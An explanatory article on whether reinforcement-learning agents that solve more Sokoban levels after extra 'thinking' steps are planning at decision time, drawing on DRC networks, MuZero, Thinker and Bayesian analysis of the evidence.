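# Gains from extra thinking time as a behavioral test of decision-time planning in agents

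## Decision-time planning and the extra-time test

The extra-time test measures whether a trained artificial agent solves more tasks when the experimenter holds it still for a few steps at the start of each one, without changing its surroundings. Some agents solve more tasks after such a pause. This gain may be a sign of planning, because the agent could be using the pause to work out where its moves would lead. Chess programs do better with more time for this reason. In other agents, whether a gain shows planning depends on what counts as planning and on what else could make a pause useful.

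### Agents, models and two times to plan

An agent, in reinforcement learning, is a program that observes the state of an environment, picks an action, receives a numerical reward and repeats the cycle in whatever state comes next. Its policy is the rule by which it picks, a function from states to probabilities over actions. The standard formalism is the Markov decision process, which Hanna and Corrado (2025), in *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?*, write as a tuple ⟨S, A, p, r, γ⟩. S is the set of states and A the set of actions. The function p(s, a) gives the probabilities of the next state when the agent takes action a in state s, r(s, a) is the reward, and γ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. The value of a policy π from state s is the discounted reward that it collects on average:

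v_π(s) = E[ Σ γ^t · r(s_t, a_t) | s_0 = s ]

Training aims at a policy whose value is as high as possible in every state.

An internal model is any part of the agent that plays the role of p by predicting how the environment changes when the agent acts. It is also called a world model or transition model. A programmer may have supplied it as a set of rules, or a network may have learned it from experience. Model-based training uses some of the agent's experience to fit such a model. *Understanding Decision-Time vs. Background Planning in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Alver and Precup, 2022) describes model-free training as using experience mainly to improve the agent's estimates of value. In model-free training, no component has the task of predicting the environment. But "model-free" describes only the training, and the trained network might still have learned to predict the effects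 of its actions because doing so earned reward.

Agents can use a model at two times. In decision-time planning, the agent waits until it has to act, then chooses its action by working out what future actions would lead to. The usual example is a chess program that examines the replies to each candidate move before playing one. Background planning uses the model to improve the policy in advance, as when an agent practices on simulated mazes during training and then, in a real maze, just looks up its stored value for each step. In Alver and Precup's terms, a decision-time planner unrolls its model forward from the current state, selects a single action, and usually discards the value estimates it computed, whereas a background planner keeps improving a stored estimate that covers many states, and acts by querying it. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*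 (2025) lists MuZero, a game-playing system that searches with a learned model, among the notable decision-time planners.

The decision-time planner can use a pause before acting to look further ahead or compare more options. The pause should make no difference to the background planner once its training has stopped, because it acts only on stored values that no longer change.

### Sokoban

Much of the evidence comes from Sokoban, a Japanese puzzle game from the early 1980s in which the player pushes boxes around a warehouse. Researchers mostly use levels with an 8×8 playing area, four boxes and four target squares. In the version used in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025), the player moves one square up, down, left or right. Stepping into a box pushes it one square in the same direction, unless a wall or another box is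 in the way, in which case nothing moves. The player cannot pull boxes. An episode ends when all four boxes are on targets or after 115 to 120 steps. The agent loses 0.01 points at every step, gains 1 for each box it pushes onto a target, loses 1 for each box it pushes off a target, and gains 10 for completing the level.

These rules make some mistakes permanent. To push a box to the right, the player has to stand on its left. If a box is in a corner, with walls above it and to its left, the player can't stand in either of those squares to push it down or right, and the walls block any push up or left. Unless the corner is a target, the level can no longer be solved, although the episode continues. Pushing a box against a long straight wall is nearly as bad, because the box can then only move along that wall.

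A less obvious mistake is to put a box on a target too early, where it blocks the only way through for the others. The agent still earns 1 point for this, so one that chases the nearest reward can lose the 10 points. Sokoban in its general form is also PSPACE-complete, meaning it belongs to a class of hard problems with no known fast general method. Because a generator can produce hundreds of thousands of levels, memorizing solutions helps an agent little.

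### Measuring the gain

Take a trained agent, stop all further training, and let it play a fixed set of levels. Call the fraction it solves S(0). Then run the same levels with k thinking steps before the first move. A thinking step, or forced no-op, is a step in which the agent receives the same observation again and its action has no effect. Call the fraction solved this time S(k). The extra-time gain is

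G(k) = S(k) − S(0)

In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) ran this test on agents they had trained without a model. Giving the agents up to ten thinking steps produced a gain of about 5% on Sokoban levels of medium difficulty, and this result started most of the later debate.

G(k) is a net gain, so it subtracts the levels an agent newly fails from those it newly solves. In a made-up example, an agent solves 700 of 1,000 levels without a pause. With a pause, it solves 60 levels it used to fail and fails 15 it used to solve. S(k) is then 74.5% and G(k) is 4.5 percentage points, while counting only newly solved levels would give 6. Bush and colleagues in one place describe their measure as the number of levels the agent fails by default but solves with five thinking steps. That measure counts only newly solved levels, so their figures may not exactly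 match a net gain.

A pause can only help an agent that carries information from one step to the next, because a network without memory computes the same output each time it receives the same observation. Guez and colleagues built a recurrent network with such memory, called Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC). It keeps a grid of activations matching the board and updates it with the same small filters at every square. DRC(D,N) has D layers and runs them N times per environment step. Each run is called a tick, so DRC(3,3) makes three ticks per step, and five thinking steps add fifteen ticks.

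Training a network with more ticks answers a different question from the extra-time test, which keeps the weights fixed and varies only the number of steps. Guez and colleagues also compared networks trained with different numbers of ticks, DRC(3,3) and DRC(1,1). The larger network has about 300,000 more parameters and does roughly three times the computation, and each network has learned its own weights. If the larger one solves more levels, the cause may be its capacity or a better strategy learned in training, and neither has much to do with how long it spends on the current level.

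The agent may rarely have seen a long run of identical observations in training, so a gain of zero could mean that the unfamiliar input disturbed it. A positive gain is easier to interpret because it appeared despite any such disturbance.

### Competing definitions of planning

The strictest definition of planning requires deliberation with an explicit model. Guez and colleagues note that many definitions are of this kind, in which the agent considers possible future situations with a forward model and chooses a suitable sequence of actions. MuZero qualifies because its designers gave it a model to learn and a search procedure to run on that model. A DRC network was given neither, so it cannot meet this definition however it behaves in Sokoban.

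Guez and colleagues thought this put too much weight on mechanism (the look-ahead) and too little on its effect (the foresight). They asked whether a definition of planning should exclude a deep network trained to imitate a planner almost perfectly. Their own approach was behaviorist. An agent that plans should generalize across a huge range of situations, learn from relatively little data, and make good use of additional thinking time. But an imitating network that had copied only the planner's final moves, and had no memory between steps, would gain nothing from extra time. It would therefore fail one of the three tests that were meant to be fairer to it.

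Bush and colleagues returned to defining planning by its mechanism, but did not require an explicit model. They define a plan as a sequence of potential future actions. An agent plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts, however it makes the predictions. They argue that this definition is close to how the term is used elsewhere. Classical AI treats planning as a search for actions that lead to a goal state, and neuroscientists have defined it as selecting actions by the desirability of their outcomes. Bush and colleagues also say that behavior such as a gain from extra time may come from mechanisms other than planning, which is why they examined the network's activations.

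Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, criticized the 2019 work for claiming internal planning without defining it precisely. They distinguished having a plan from searching for one, and said that a network causally represents a plan if it passes two tests. First, a probe, which is a simple classifier m trained to read information out of the network's activations, can predict the agent's later actions. This is written a_k ≈ m(z_t, s_k), where z_t is the network's current internal state, s_k is a later state of the board and a_k is the action the agent takes there. Second, editing z_t changes the later actions in the way the probe indicates. The second test is needed because the probe also receives s_k and might predict the action from the board alone.

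Search also requires the agent to generate several complete or partial plans, evaluate their predicted outcomes and select the one with the highest value. An agent can have a plan in the first sense without searching, for example if it builds a single plan and repairs it as it goes.

The same result, a gain of about 5% for a DRC network, gets a different verdict under each definition:

| Definition | Verdict from the gain alone | Verdict after study of the network's insides |
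|---|---|---|
| Deliberation with an explicit model | Not planning | Still not planning |
| Behaviorist, Guez and colleagues | One of three marks of planning | Makes no difference |
| Three conditions, Bush and colleagues | Open | Planning |
| Causally represented plan, Taufeeque and colleagues | Open | Plan present |
| Search, Taufeeque and colleagues | Open | No sign of it (low confidence) |

The disagreement is partly about terms. A network that repairs one plan until it works might satisfy the three conditions and still fail the test for search, so people could describe the network correctly and still disagree about what to call it. The disagreement is also partly factual, because Bush and colleagues think that what they observed resembles a search running forward from the boxes and backward from the targets.

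The behaviorist definition makes benefiting from a pause part of what planning means, so under it a gain from extra time is not evidence of some further fact. There is an inference to assess only if planning is a process inside the agent that the gain might or might not reveal. Decision-time planning, as defined earlier, is such a process. Its definition is closest to the three conditions, since the agent has to work out consequences somehow and so needs an internal model in the broad sense, although the model need not be a separate component.

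### What a gain is evidence for

A gain supports the hypothesis of planning only so far as a gain is likelier with planning than without it. Bayes' rule makes this exact. Write H for "the agent plans at decision time" and E for "the agent shows a gain". Then

P(H | E) = P(E | H) · P(H) / [ P(E | H) · P(H) + P(E | not H) · P(not H) ]

Suppose that before the test someone thinks the probability that an agent plans is 0.3. They think a planner would show a gain with probability 0.8, and an agent that does not plan would show one with probability 0.4. The probability for a planner should be below 1 because a planner with an inaccurate model may get little from planning longer, and one that had already found its plan within the first step would get nothing. If the agent shows a gain, the posterior probability that it plans is (0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.7) = 0.24 / 0.52, or about 0.46.

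So the gain has moved this person from thinking planning unlikely to thinking it slightly less likely than not. These inputs are only illustrative, but they show how much the conclusion depends on the probability that an agent without planning would also show a gain. If that probability is 0.1 instead of 0.4, the posterior rises to about 0.77. If it is 0.8, the posterior stays at the prior of 0.3, however large or well replicated the gain may be. Testing more levels makes it more certain that the gain is real but doesn't change this probability.

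That probability depends on what else could produce a gain. There are five main candidates:

- **Iterative refinement.** The network improves its answer by applying the same operation again and again, and the operation need not predict the effects of any action.
- **Time for information to spread.** Small filters pass information between neighboring squares, so facts about one side of the board may need several passes to influence a decision on the other.
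- **A switch to a better stored policy.** The network already contains more than one way of behaving, and the extra steps move it into a better one. Hanna and Corrado model thinking in this way, with no forward prediction or search.
- **More attempts to select from.** Extra computation yields more candidate answers, and something picks out a good one, even though no single attempt is better than before.
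- **Mere delay of an irreversible move.** The network's memory starts each level blank, and the pause keeps the agent from making a fatal push before its activations have settled.

The clause about settling is necessary in the last of these because a Sokoban board does not change while the agent waits. Postponing a push can help only if the network's internal state has changed by the time the agent pushes.

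Some of the candidates are compatible with planning. Iterative refinement is the hardest to distinguish from it, because the distinction depends on what the repeated operation does. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found filters in a DRC(3,3) network that encode the change of position each move produces and extend planned paths one square at a time. In that network, refinement, the spread of information across the board and planning look like the same process. Another network might repeat an operation that neither encodes the effects of moves nor extends paths, and its G(k) could still be the same.

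## Agents that are known to consult a model

The Bayes calculation requires the probability that an agent that plans will show a gain, which the worked example assumed to be 0.8. Agents built to search with a model provide evidence about this number because they are known to plan. Their gains vary widely between tasks. In Go, MuZero benefits from searches a hundred times longer than those it trained with, but in some video games longer searches give it no gain or make it play worse.

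### How MuZero picks a move

DeepMind built MuZero to play Go, chess, shogi and 57 Atari video games, and it chooses its moves by searching a tree of possible futures. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, gave it a network with three parts:

s⁰ = h(o₁, …, o_t)

r^k, s^k = g(s^(k−1), a^k)

p^k, v^k = f(s^k)

The function h turns the observations so far into a hidden state s⁰. The function g takes a hidden state and a candidate action and predicts the reward and the next hidden state, so g is the internal model. The function f takes a hidden state and outputs p, a probability for each action, and v, an estimate of the state's value. Training only requires that the predicted rewards, policies and values be accurate, so the hidden states need not resemble the board or the screen.

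MuZero then runs a fixed number of simulations. Each one starts at the current state and moves down the tree, at every state taking the action with the highest score:

Q(s, a) + c · P(s, a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

Here Q(s, a) is the average value of the earlier simulations that took action a in state s, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. P(s, a) is the probability f assigns to that action, N(s, a) is the number of times the search has tried it, and N(s) is the total for all actions in that state. The factor c starts at 1.25 and grows very slowly. The second term is larger for actions to which the network assigns a high probability but which the search has rarely tried.

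Suppose 16 simulations have passed through the current state, 13 by action A and 3 by action B. The average value is 0.6 for A and 0.5 for B, and their probabilities are 0.7 and 0.3. A scores 0.6 + 0.25 = 0.85 and B scores 0.5 + 0.375 = 0.875, so the next simulation tries B despite its lower average. When the simulation reaches an action that is not yet in the tree, g predicts what follows, f estimates its value, and the tree grows by one node. MuZero passes this value back up the path, combining it with the predicted rewards, and updates each average along it. If the simulation through B returns 0.9, B's average rises from 0.5 to (3 × 0.5 + 0.9) / 4 = 0.6. After the last simulation, MuZero chooses its real move based on how often it tried each action from the current state.

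MuZero runs a new search for every move. If an experimenter gave it thinking steps in Sokoban, it would search the same board several times, with the same number of simulations each time, and act only on the last search. It would probably show no gain from the extra time, even though it plans, because the added steps wouldn't make that last search any larger. For an agent like this, the fair equivalent of a longer pause is more simulations per move.

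### Longer searches in Go and Atari

Schrittwieser and colleagues trained MuZero to play Go with 800 simulations per move, which take about a tenth of a second. They then fixed the weights and let it search for up to ten seconds per move. Its strength kept rising with search time, and it matched AlphaZero, an earlier program that searches with the real rules of the game.

MuZero trained on Atari with 50 simulations per move. In testing, its average score across the 57 games improved slightly with more simulations, up to about 100, then levelled off and dipped a little in the longest searches. It already played well with a single simulation, when the policy network alone chooses the move.

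Schrittwieser and colleagues offer two explanations for the flat curve in Atari. The learned model may be less accurate there than in Go, or the policy network may have absorbed the benefits of search by the end of training. With a better model, longer searches should improve performance in the first case but make little difference in the second.

### Search in training and search at test time

*On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues, 2020) reports experiments that bear on both explanations. During training, MuZero uses search to produce the targets that its policy network learns to imitate and to pick the moves that generate new experience. At test time, it uses search to pick the moves that are scored. Hamrick and colleagues trained versions of MuZero on eight tasks with some of these uses switched off. They scaled the scores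 so that an untrained agent gets 0 and the full MuZero gets 100. A version that looked only one step ahead, and only to compute training targets, reached a median of 46.7. Full search for both training purposes raised this to 90.3, and search at test time added the remaining 9.7 points.

The median hides large differences between tasks. All the agents in this table used search throughout training:

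| Task | Score without search at test time | Score with search at test time | Scaled score without search (full MuZero = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot (swinging up a pendulum) | 203 | 620 | 33 |
| 9×9 Go (games won against the program Pachi) | 40% | 72% | 56 |
| Humanoid (standing up) | 692 | 788 | 88 |
| Sokoban (levels solved) | 85% | 97% | 88 |
| Ms. Pacman | 41,960 | 45,347 | 93 |
| Cheetah (running) | 840 | 886 | 95 |
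| Minipacman | 300 | 310 | 97 |
| Hero | 29,970 | 29,917 | 100 |

In Hero, the agent runs 50 simulations with its model before choosing a move, but scores no better than when it acts directly from its policy network. An agent can therefore consult a model at every decision without benefiting from it.

Hamrick and colleagues also replaced the learned model with the environment's own simulator, which makes no errors. Across tasks, searches of 25 to 625 simulations with it beat the normal MuZero by a median of only about 2 points. So on most of these tasks an inaccurate model cannot be the main reason for the small gains. More likely, the policy network had already learned what search could add. Ms. Pacman is an exception, where the score more than doubled with 625 simulations. But the simulator also gave the agent information it normally lacks, such as when the ghosts would stop being edible.

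In Sokoban, search at test time with only 25 simulations per move added 12 percentage points to MuZero's performance, more than twice the gain of about 5% that Guez and colleagues found for their DRC network. However, the 12 points are the difference between no search and normal search, while the extra-time test compares the normal amount of thinking with more. MuZero already solves 96% or 97% of levels with its normal search, so further simulations can add at most 3 or 4 points. The two sets of levels may differ in difficulty, but the DRC network gained more than that without a built-in model, so the size of the gain is a poor guide to how much an agent plans.

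The assumed 0.8 chance that a planning agent shows a gain also looks too high. Hamrick and colleagues tested searches of up to 625 simulations on every task except Go. With more simulations, scores rose slightly in Acrobot and Sokoban, fell in Minipacman, and did not clearly change in the other four tasks. Seven tasks are too few to settle the probability, but if it is 0.5 and the example's other two numbers stay the same (a prior of 0.3, and a 0.4 chance that an agent without planning shows a gain), a gain raises the probability of planning only to 0.35. The absence of a gain lowers it to 0.26, compared with about 0.13 under the original assumption.

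### Agents that learn how to use their model

MuZero's designers wrote its search procedure by hand, whereas the agent in *Thinker* (Chung, Anokhin and Krueger, 2023) learns its own. The agent takes 19 imaginary steps before each real one. In an imaginary step it picks an action, a learned model predicts the result, and the agent either continues from there or resets to the real current state. It must reset after five imaginary moves in a row. It also receives a running summary of each action's average and best predicted return and the number of times it has tried that action. Only real steps earn reward, so the agent has a reason to use the model only if doing so helps it in the real game.

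Thinker solved 95% of Sokoban levels after 50 million frames of training, while the same learning algorithm without the model solved 57%. The trained agent had learned, among other things, to reset as soon as an imagined move led to a state it could not undo. When Chung and colleagues kept the weights fixed and varied the number of imaginary steps, planning still improved performance significantly at the end of training. This is close to an extra-time test on an agent known to plan.

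They also trained separate agents with different numbers of steps. Nine imaginary steps per move were enough for the best result. An agent trained with none did worse than the plain algorithm, apparently because it relied too much on the value estimates in its input and neglected the board. Randomly hiding those estimates 20% of the time removed the deficit, so the deficit came from training rather than the lack of thinking time.

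On Atari games, Chung and colleagues compared the planning agent with a base policy that had learned to imitate its moves but did no planning. The median score was 261% with planning and 160% for the base policy, where 100% is a human tester's score. Planning raised the score in Chopper Command from 43,691 to 843,973 and made almost no difference in Alien (229 and 230). In Asterix, the planning agent scored 85,254 and the base policy 238,993. Most of these figures come from a single training run, so the result for any one game could be partly luck.

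Thinker learns what to imagine but not how long to think, because its number of imaginary steps is fixed. *A recurrent network model of planning explains hippocampal replay and human behavior* (Jensen, Hennequin and Mattar, Nature Neuroscience, 2024) describes an agent that learns both when to plan and for how long. The agent is a recurrent network that navigates a maze and can either take a real step or imagine a sequence of moves drawn from its own policy, called a rollout. The result of a rollout feeds back into the network and can change its next move. Rollouts take time that the agent could have spent moving, so they are worthwhile only if they improve its later moves enough. The agent learned to plan when planning was beneficial, which helped to explain why people think for longer at some points in the task than at others. An agent like this may also gain little from extra time because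 it has already taken the time it needs.

### Comparing planners with other agents

In *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024) compared four kinds of agent in Sokoban. They classed MuZero and Thinker as explicit planners, the DRC network as an implicit planner, and IMPALA, a standard model-free agent, as a non-planner. They trained a separate network to predict each agent's next five actions, and counted a prediction as correct only if all five were right. They did not measure gains from extra thinking time.

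For MuZero, the predictor was right 40% of the time when it had only the current board and action, and 87% of the time when it also had the path that MuZero's search had visited most. Seeing Thinker's plans improved its accuracy similarly. Seeing the agent's activations helped only moderately for both the DRC network and IMPALA.

Activations from the DRC network and from IMPALA both gave a moderate improvement, though one might expect the DRC network's to help clearly more if it stores plans and IMPALA does not. Chung and colleagues say the activations may contain plans, or may just describe the board in a form that is easier to learn from. Deciding between these explanations requires studying how the network works internally, which they left to others.

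The grouping can't serve as evidence that a gain from extra thinking time indicates planning, since the DRC network was included partly because Guez and colleagues had reported such a gain. The version of IMPALA in this comparison also had no recurrent memory, so it could not have benefited from thinking steps. A model-free agent with memory and no sign of planning would have been a more useful contrast.

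### More search or better predictions

An agent with a model can spend extra computation on trying more plans or on predicting the results of each plan more accurately. Two papers from 2026 examine the second option, using the same type of planner. The planner samples many action sequences, predicts the state each one leads to, and scores each sequence by that state's distance from the goal. It keeps the best few, called the elites, samples new sequences similar to them, and repeats.

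In *GOALPOST*, Zou, Yin and colleagues (2026) studied agents that adjust their model while they work, taking a small training step on their recent prediction errors each time before they replan. Because the weights change, the benefit is not strictly a gain from extra time, but it raises the same question about its source. On PushObj, a task in which the agent pushes an object to a target position, these adjustments raised success from about 34% to 60%. The obvious explanation is that the adjusted model better predicts how the outcome depends on the action.

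To test this, they split the change in the model's prediction for each candidate plan a into two parts:

Δ(a) = δ + δ̃(a)

The first part, δ, is the average change over all candidate plans, and δ̃(a) is the remainder for plan a. Adding only δ to the original model's predictions recovered 94% of the gain, while keeping only δ̃(a) recovered none of it. The planner scores plans only by their distance to the goal, so shifting every prediction by δ has the same effect as moving the goal by −δ. The adjustment had therefore mostly corrected the planner's effective goal and had barely improved its predictions of how the results of different actions differ. A random shift of the same size did not help, and reversing δ lowered performance by 10.7 points.

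The finding is less clear elsewhere. Adding δ helped in all 32 settings where the adjustments gained at least 5 points, but removing it took away most of the gain in only 18 of them. Still, PushObj shows that an agent can use a model for every decision and improve a great deal without learning much more about what its actions do.

Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *DeepJEPA*, left the search unchanged and spent the extra computation inside each predicted step, which their model could refine up to four times. Computing every step four times did not beat computing it once on any of five control tasks. Refining only the steps that the network selected beat the best fixed setting on four tasks, by 0.9 to 3.3 points, and tied on the fifth, with an average of 1.00 to 1.26 computations per step. These gains are weak evidence, because Jin and colleagues picked the best of five thresholds on the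 same episodes they reported. The largest gain, 3.3 points on a task called Cube Triple, amounts to five episodes out of 150.

Their explanation of why refinement so often has no effect is more convincing. The planner uses the predictions only to choose which candidates become elites. Let γ be the gap in score between the worst elite and the best non-elite candidate. If refinement changes every candidate's score by less than γ/2, the elites stay the same, and the next round of planning is the same as it would have been without refinement.

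Refining every step on Cube Triple, by using four computations instead of one, produced no net gain in successful episodes. The agent succeeded under both settings in 106 episodes and failed under both in 34. It succeeded only with four computations in five episodes and only with one in another five. Jin and colleagues reran those ten episodes with three new random seeds for the search. Of the 30 reruns, 23 showed no difference between the settings, five reversed the original result, and only two repeated it, so most of the apparent help and harm was chance.

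### Rise, plateau and fall

Even when an agent is known to plan, more search can affect its success in different ways. Schrittwieser and colleagues found that MuZero's strength in Go rose over the whole range of search they tested. Zou and colleagues found that success on PushObj, without any adjustment to the model, rose from 23% with 3 rounds of sampling to 41% with 30, but did not improve further with 100.

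More search can also lower performance. With 625 simulations, the agents that Hamrick and colleagues tested scored a median of 4.7 points below their normal level. A likely cause is that model errors accumulate. Each prediction starts from the previous predicted state, so a small early mistake can grow with every step. Longer searches tend to extend further ahead, where the predictions are worse.

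Experiments with unfamiliar Minipacman mazes partly support this explanation. Scores with the learned model improved very slightly up to 125 simulations and then dropped sharply, while scores with the exact simulator did not begin to fall until 3,125 simulations. The simulator makes no prediction errors, so the later fall must come from the policy network and the value estimates, which the search also relies on.

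Hamrick and colleagues found the same weakness in Sokoban when they replaced MuZero's search with a breadth-first one, which tries every action in turn. Their version of the game has five actions, so five simulations are enough to try each one once and pick the one with the highest estimated value. This did much worse than using the policy network without search. The value estimates were probably unreliable for moves that the agent rarely makes, and MuZero's usual search avoids most of the damage by seldom trying such moves. The longer a search runs, the more chances it has to find a plan that looks good only because the agent has misjudged it.

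## The 2019 no-op experiment in Sokoban

MuZero and Thinker can plan because their designers gave them a model and a way to use it. Guez and colleagues at DeepMind asked whether an agent could learn to plan without being given either. Other researchers had trained agents from reward alone, but with networks shaped like a planning algorithm. ATreeC, for example, arranges its network as a search tree, and a value iteration network (VIN) repeats the update of a classical method for computing values. Guez and colleagues used only general-purpose network parts, then tested whether the trained network could make use of extra time.

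### The DRC network

The DRC network takes a picture of the board as input. Convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters everywhere, turn the picture into the encoded observation i_t, a 10×10 grid with 32 numbers for each square of the board, including the outer walls.

The network's memory is in its ConvLSTM layers. An LSTM is a recurrent network that stores numbers in cells. Its gates, with values between 0 and 1, control how much old content it keeps, how much new content it writes and how much it passes on. A ConvLSTM has separate cells for every square of the grid and computes their gates from that square and its eight neighbors:

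new cell = keep × old cell + write × candidate

output = pass × tanh(new cell)

The candidate is the proposed new content, a number between −1 and 1. Tanh squeezes the cell's value into the same range. If the keep gate is 0.9, the old value is 1.0, the write gate is 0.5 and the candidate is −0.4, the new value is 0.9 × 1.0 + 0.5 × (−0.4) = 0.7. This lets a layer hold information for many steps or overwrite it in one.

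Let s stand for all the cells and outputs of the D layers together. One tick runs s and i_t through the layers once. Call this function f_θ, where θ is the trained weights. In each environment step, the network applies it N times:

s_t = f_θ( … f_θ( f_θ(s_(t−1), i_t), i_t) … , i_t)

Each layer has its own weights and reuses them at every tick. The top layer's output also feeds back into the bottom layer at the next tick. After the last tick, fully connected layers take the whole grid as input and produce the action probabilities and an estimate of the state's value. A thinking step applies f_θ N more times with i_t unchanged, so only s can change.

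A 3×3 filter moves information one square per layer update. DRC(3,3) makes nine layer updates per step, enough to cross the 8×8 playing area, while DRC(1,1) makes one. To speed this up, Guez and colleagues added a shortcut called pool-and-inject. For each of a layer's 32 output channels, the network takes the maximum and the average over the whole board, applies a linear transformation, and copies the result to every square at the next tick. The result can indicate that a feature is present on the board, but not where it is. Networks without the shortcut learned more slowly at first but eventually performed equally well.

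### Training without a model

Guez and colleagues trained the network with an actor-critic method. The actor is the policy π, and the critic is the value estimate v. After the agent takes action a_t and collects a return g_t, training changes the policy's weights in the direction

(g_t − v(h_t)) · ∇_θ log π(a_t | h_t)

where h_t is the sequence of observations so far. Suppose the critic expected a return of 4 and the agent collected 6. The difference is 2, so the update makes the action more likely in that situation. With a return of 3, the update would make it less likely. The critic meanwhile learns to bring v closer to the returns that follow. The version they used, V-trace, also corrects for the fact that the 200 copies of the agent that collect experience may be running slightly outdated weights.

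Guez and colleagues did not train the network to predict the next board. They computed each update over stretches of 20 steps, so an update could strengthen a computation at one step that helped only several steps later. Training could therefore encourage the network to carry unfinished computations forward in its memory.

### The Boxoban levels

The levels come from a generator that Weber, Racanière and colleagues (2017), in *Imagination-Augmented Agents for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built for an earlier agent. It carves corridors out of solid wall with a random walk, picks squares for the targets and the player, and places a box on every target. Then it plays the game backward, pulling boxes away from the targets, so every level has a solution. Among the positions it reaches, it keeps the one with the highest score:

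number of switches between boxes × total distance of the boxes from their targets

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2018) released three sets of these puzzles in *boxoban levels*. The success rates below are the best that Guez and colleagues reported on each set within 2 billion training steps.

| Set | Size | How the levels were chosen | Best success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 900,000 for training | Straight from the generator | 99% |
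| Medium | 450,000 for training, 50,000 for validation | A DRC(1,1) policy failed in ten attempts, with its memory reset at every step | 95% |
| Hard | 3,332 | Medium levels on which a DRC(3,3) policy failed in ten attempts | 80% |

The policy used to filter the medium set solved about 95% of unfiltered levels even without memory, so at most about 5% of the generator's levels would qualify as medium.

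### Generalization and data efficiency

Guez and colleagues tested for the first two of their three marks of planning, which were generalization and learning from limited data, by comparing DRC(3,3) with other networks on unfiltered levels it had not trained on.

| Network | Levels solved after 20 million training steps | After 1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| DRC(3,3) | 80% | 99% |
| ResNet (deep feedforward network) | 14% | 96% |
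| Plain convolutional network | 25% | 92% |
| I2A (uses a learned model) | 21% | 84% |
| Fully connected LSTM, three layers and three ticks | 5% | 74% |
| ATreeC | 1% | 57% |
| VIN | 12% | 56% |

I2A, Weber and colleagues' agent, is the only one here with an explicit model trained to predict the environment. For each possible action, it simulates a sequence of moves starting with that action. A recurrent network summarizes each sequence, and the policy takes the summaries and the real observation as input. Weber and colleagues had reported more than 90% for the version that simulates 15 steps ahead. Guez and colleagues attribute their lower figure partly to a fixed training set, which the agent overfitted, and partly to training the model alongside the agent instead of beforehand.

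DRC(3,3) also generalized better to unfamiliar levels. When Guez and colleagues trained the agents on levels with four boxes and tested them on levels with seven, DRC(3,3) lost 3.5 percentage points and DRC(1,1) lost 18.5. I2A had lost 34 points in the original I2A work, from 87% to 53%.

The larger DRC network also needed less variety in its training levels. With only 10,000 training levels, DRC(3,3)'s success rate was 6.5 percentage points lower on test levels than on training levels, while DRC(1,1)'s was 33.5 points lower. With 1,000 levels, the networks did worse even on the levels they had trained on. Guez and colleagues suggest that a set this small has too few easy levels for an agent to learn from before it meets the harder ones.

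These results show that an agent can become very good at Sokoban without a built-in model, but they don't show that it plans, since the ResNet also solved 96% of new levels.

### The no-op test

To test for the third mark of planning, a gain from extra thinking time, Guez and colleagues had networks trained on unfiltered levels take up to ten no-ops at the start of each episode. They tested five networks on the same 5,000 medium-difficulty levels.

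Guez and colleagues found a gain of about 5% in the DRC networks, including the small DRC(1,1), but not in a fully connected LSTM with one layer and one tick. If the 5% is in percentage points, a network with this gain solved a net total of about 250 more levels out of 5,000. Even if the runs with and without no-ops were independent, the standard error of the difference for one network would be at most √2 × √(0.25 / 5,000), or 1 percentage point, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Taufeeque and colleagues later found a similar gain in networks they trained themselves.

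Guez and colleagues concluded that the networks had learned a strategy "computed and refined through a series of identical steps", and called this "one of the essential properties of a planning algorithm". The evidence supports the first statement better than the second, because iterative refinement is not always planning.

The three marks also did not always occur together. DRC(1,1) gained from extra time but overfitted badly when training levels were scarce. If all three marks came from one ability to plan, we would expect a network that gained from extra time to overfit less. DRC(1,1) may plan badly, but the gain alone is not enough to tell whether it plans badly or doesn't plan at all.

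### The LSTM and ResNet comparisons

The LSTM result shows that recurrence alone is not enough for a network to benefit from a pause. It also rules out the possibility that the no-ops make the levels easier for every agent.

But the LSTM played much worse. Even the larger version, with three layers and three ticks, solved only 74% of unfiltered levels, and medium levels are harder. The LSTM also had far less memory. It compressed the encoded board into 200 numbers and kept 200 cells, whereas a single ConvLSTM layer keeps 10 × 10 × 32 = 3,200. A network that represents the board poorly may gain nothing from extra thinking time, whether or not it plans. A better control would be a network that is known not to plan but solves as many medium levels as the DRC networks do.

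The LSTM also differs from the DRC networks in how information travels. Its layers are fully connected, so a single update can combine information from opposite corners of the board. Because the LSTM doesn't need extra time for information to spread, the spreading explanation predicts what Guez and colleagues found, a gain for the DRC networks and none for the LSTM.

Comparing DRC(1,1) with DRC(3,3) partly tests whether the gain comes only from giving information time to spread across the playing area. If so, DRC(1,1) should gain clearly more from ten no-ops, because its filters need about six or seven steps to carry information across, while those of DRC(3,3) can do it in one. Guez and colleagues give a single figure of about 5% for both, which counts somewhat against the simplest version of this explanation. The test is weak because pool-and-inject gives both networks a shortcut, and because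 solving a level may require information to cross the board several times.

The test can't be applied to the ResNet, because the network has no memory. Guez and colleagues point out that a deep feedforward network could in principle run an iterative procedure within a single step, but could not save the result for the next one. The test therefore can't detect planning that starts and finishes within a step.

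The sizes of these networks are a poor basis for comparison. The 2019 paper lists 52.6 million parameters for the ResNet and 2.0 million for DRC(3,3), which would make the DRC network's advantage remarkable. But Taufeeque and colleagues counted 3.07 million and 1.29 million in their own versions, and the original team told them that some of the published numbers were typos.

### Repetition within a step

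Guez and colleagues varied how the network divides its updates between layers and ticks. DRC(1,9), DRC(3,3) and DRC(9,1) all make nine layer updates per step. DRC(1,9) repeats one layer nine times and did worse than DRC(3,3). DRC(9,1) runs nine different layers once each and learned slowly at first. But when trained on medium levels, it overtook DRC(3,3), solving 94% of levels after a billion steps, compared with 91.5% for DRC(3,3).

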